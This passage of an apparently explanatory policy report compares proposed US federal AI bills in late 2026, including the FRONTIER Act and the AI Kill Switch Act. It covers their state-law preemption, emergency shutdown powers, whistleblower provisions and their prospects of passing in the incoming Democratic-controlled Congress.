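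But officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason for an order. The order against Anthropic relied partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use its models. An official could cite that danger again and say that the restriction did not depend on a catastrophic risk. The clause should apply to any order that takes a model away from American users, whatever reason officials give.

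The FRONTIER Act could also override much of the Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both unchanged. Under its terms, no other law authorises such restrictions unless it expressly refers to the FRONTIER procedure, and the Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland security officials would then have trouble enforcing a shutdown based on a catastrophic risk. Congress should choose one department to issue emergency orders, or state how the two powers interact.

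The FRONTIER Act's register covers much the same facts as New York's, but the bill gives officials no stated power to demand others. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the bill is meant to override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

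That override has drawn the most criticism. Trahan argues that developers need a "single, clear national standard", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* objects to displacing state laws with a federal one that might fail in court. It also criticises the sponsors for dropping the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft. Employees could report a danger confidentially but would have no new protection against losing their jobs. Whistleblower protections also matter for discretion, because without them officials would depend mostly on what developers and their paid evaluators told them.

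In a statement reposted by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, praised the bill's audits and its narrower override. ARI also says the bill is better than the draft in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does, and no bill text had followed a week later. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revised version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. A federal minimum would let states correct mistakes in the federal law, but developers could again face several regulators with different demands.

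### Prospects in the new Congress

The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but committees must start over.

| Proposal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees; Trahan is reworking it |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced November 10; in the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
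| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee; Lieu wants a vote before January 3 |
| Anthropic's draft | A company proposal that lawmakers had seen by mid-October |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493) | In the House Oversight and Senate Commerce committees |

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest House post, which should help his bill. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the proposed ban, wants it at the top of the agenda on the first day.

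The Democratic majority is too small to pass most bills without Republicans, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes and Democrats are four short. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

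Given these numbers, proposals with sponsors from both parties are more likely to pass. In September, Obernolte, Franklin and a third Republican joined seven Democrats in a letter urging House leaders to act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). But Obernolte had not endorsed Trahan's changes to their bill by December 1. If he does not endorse them, the new version may please more Democrats but be harder to enact.
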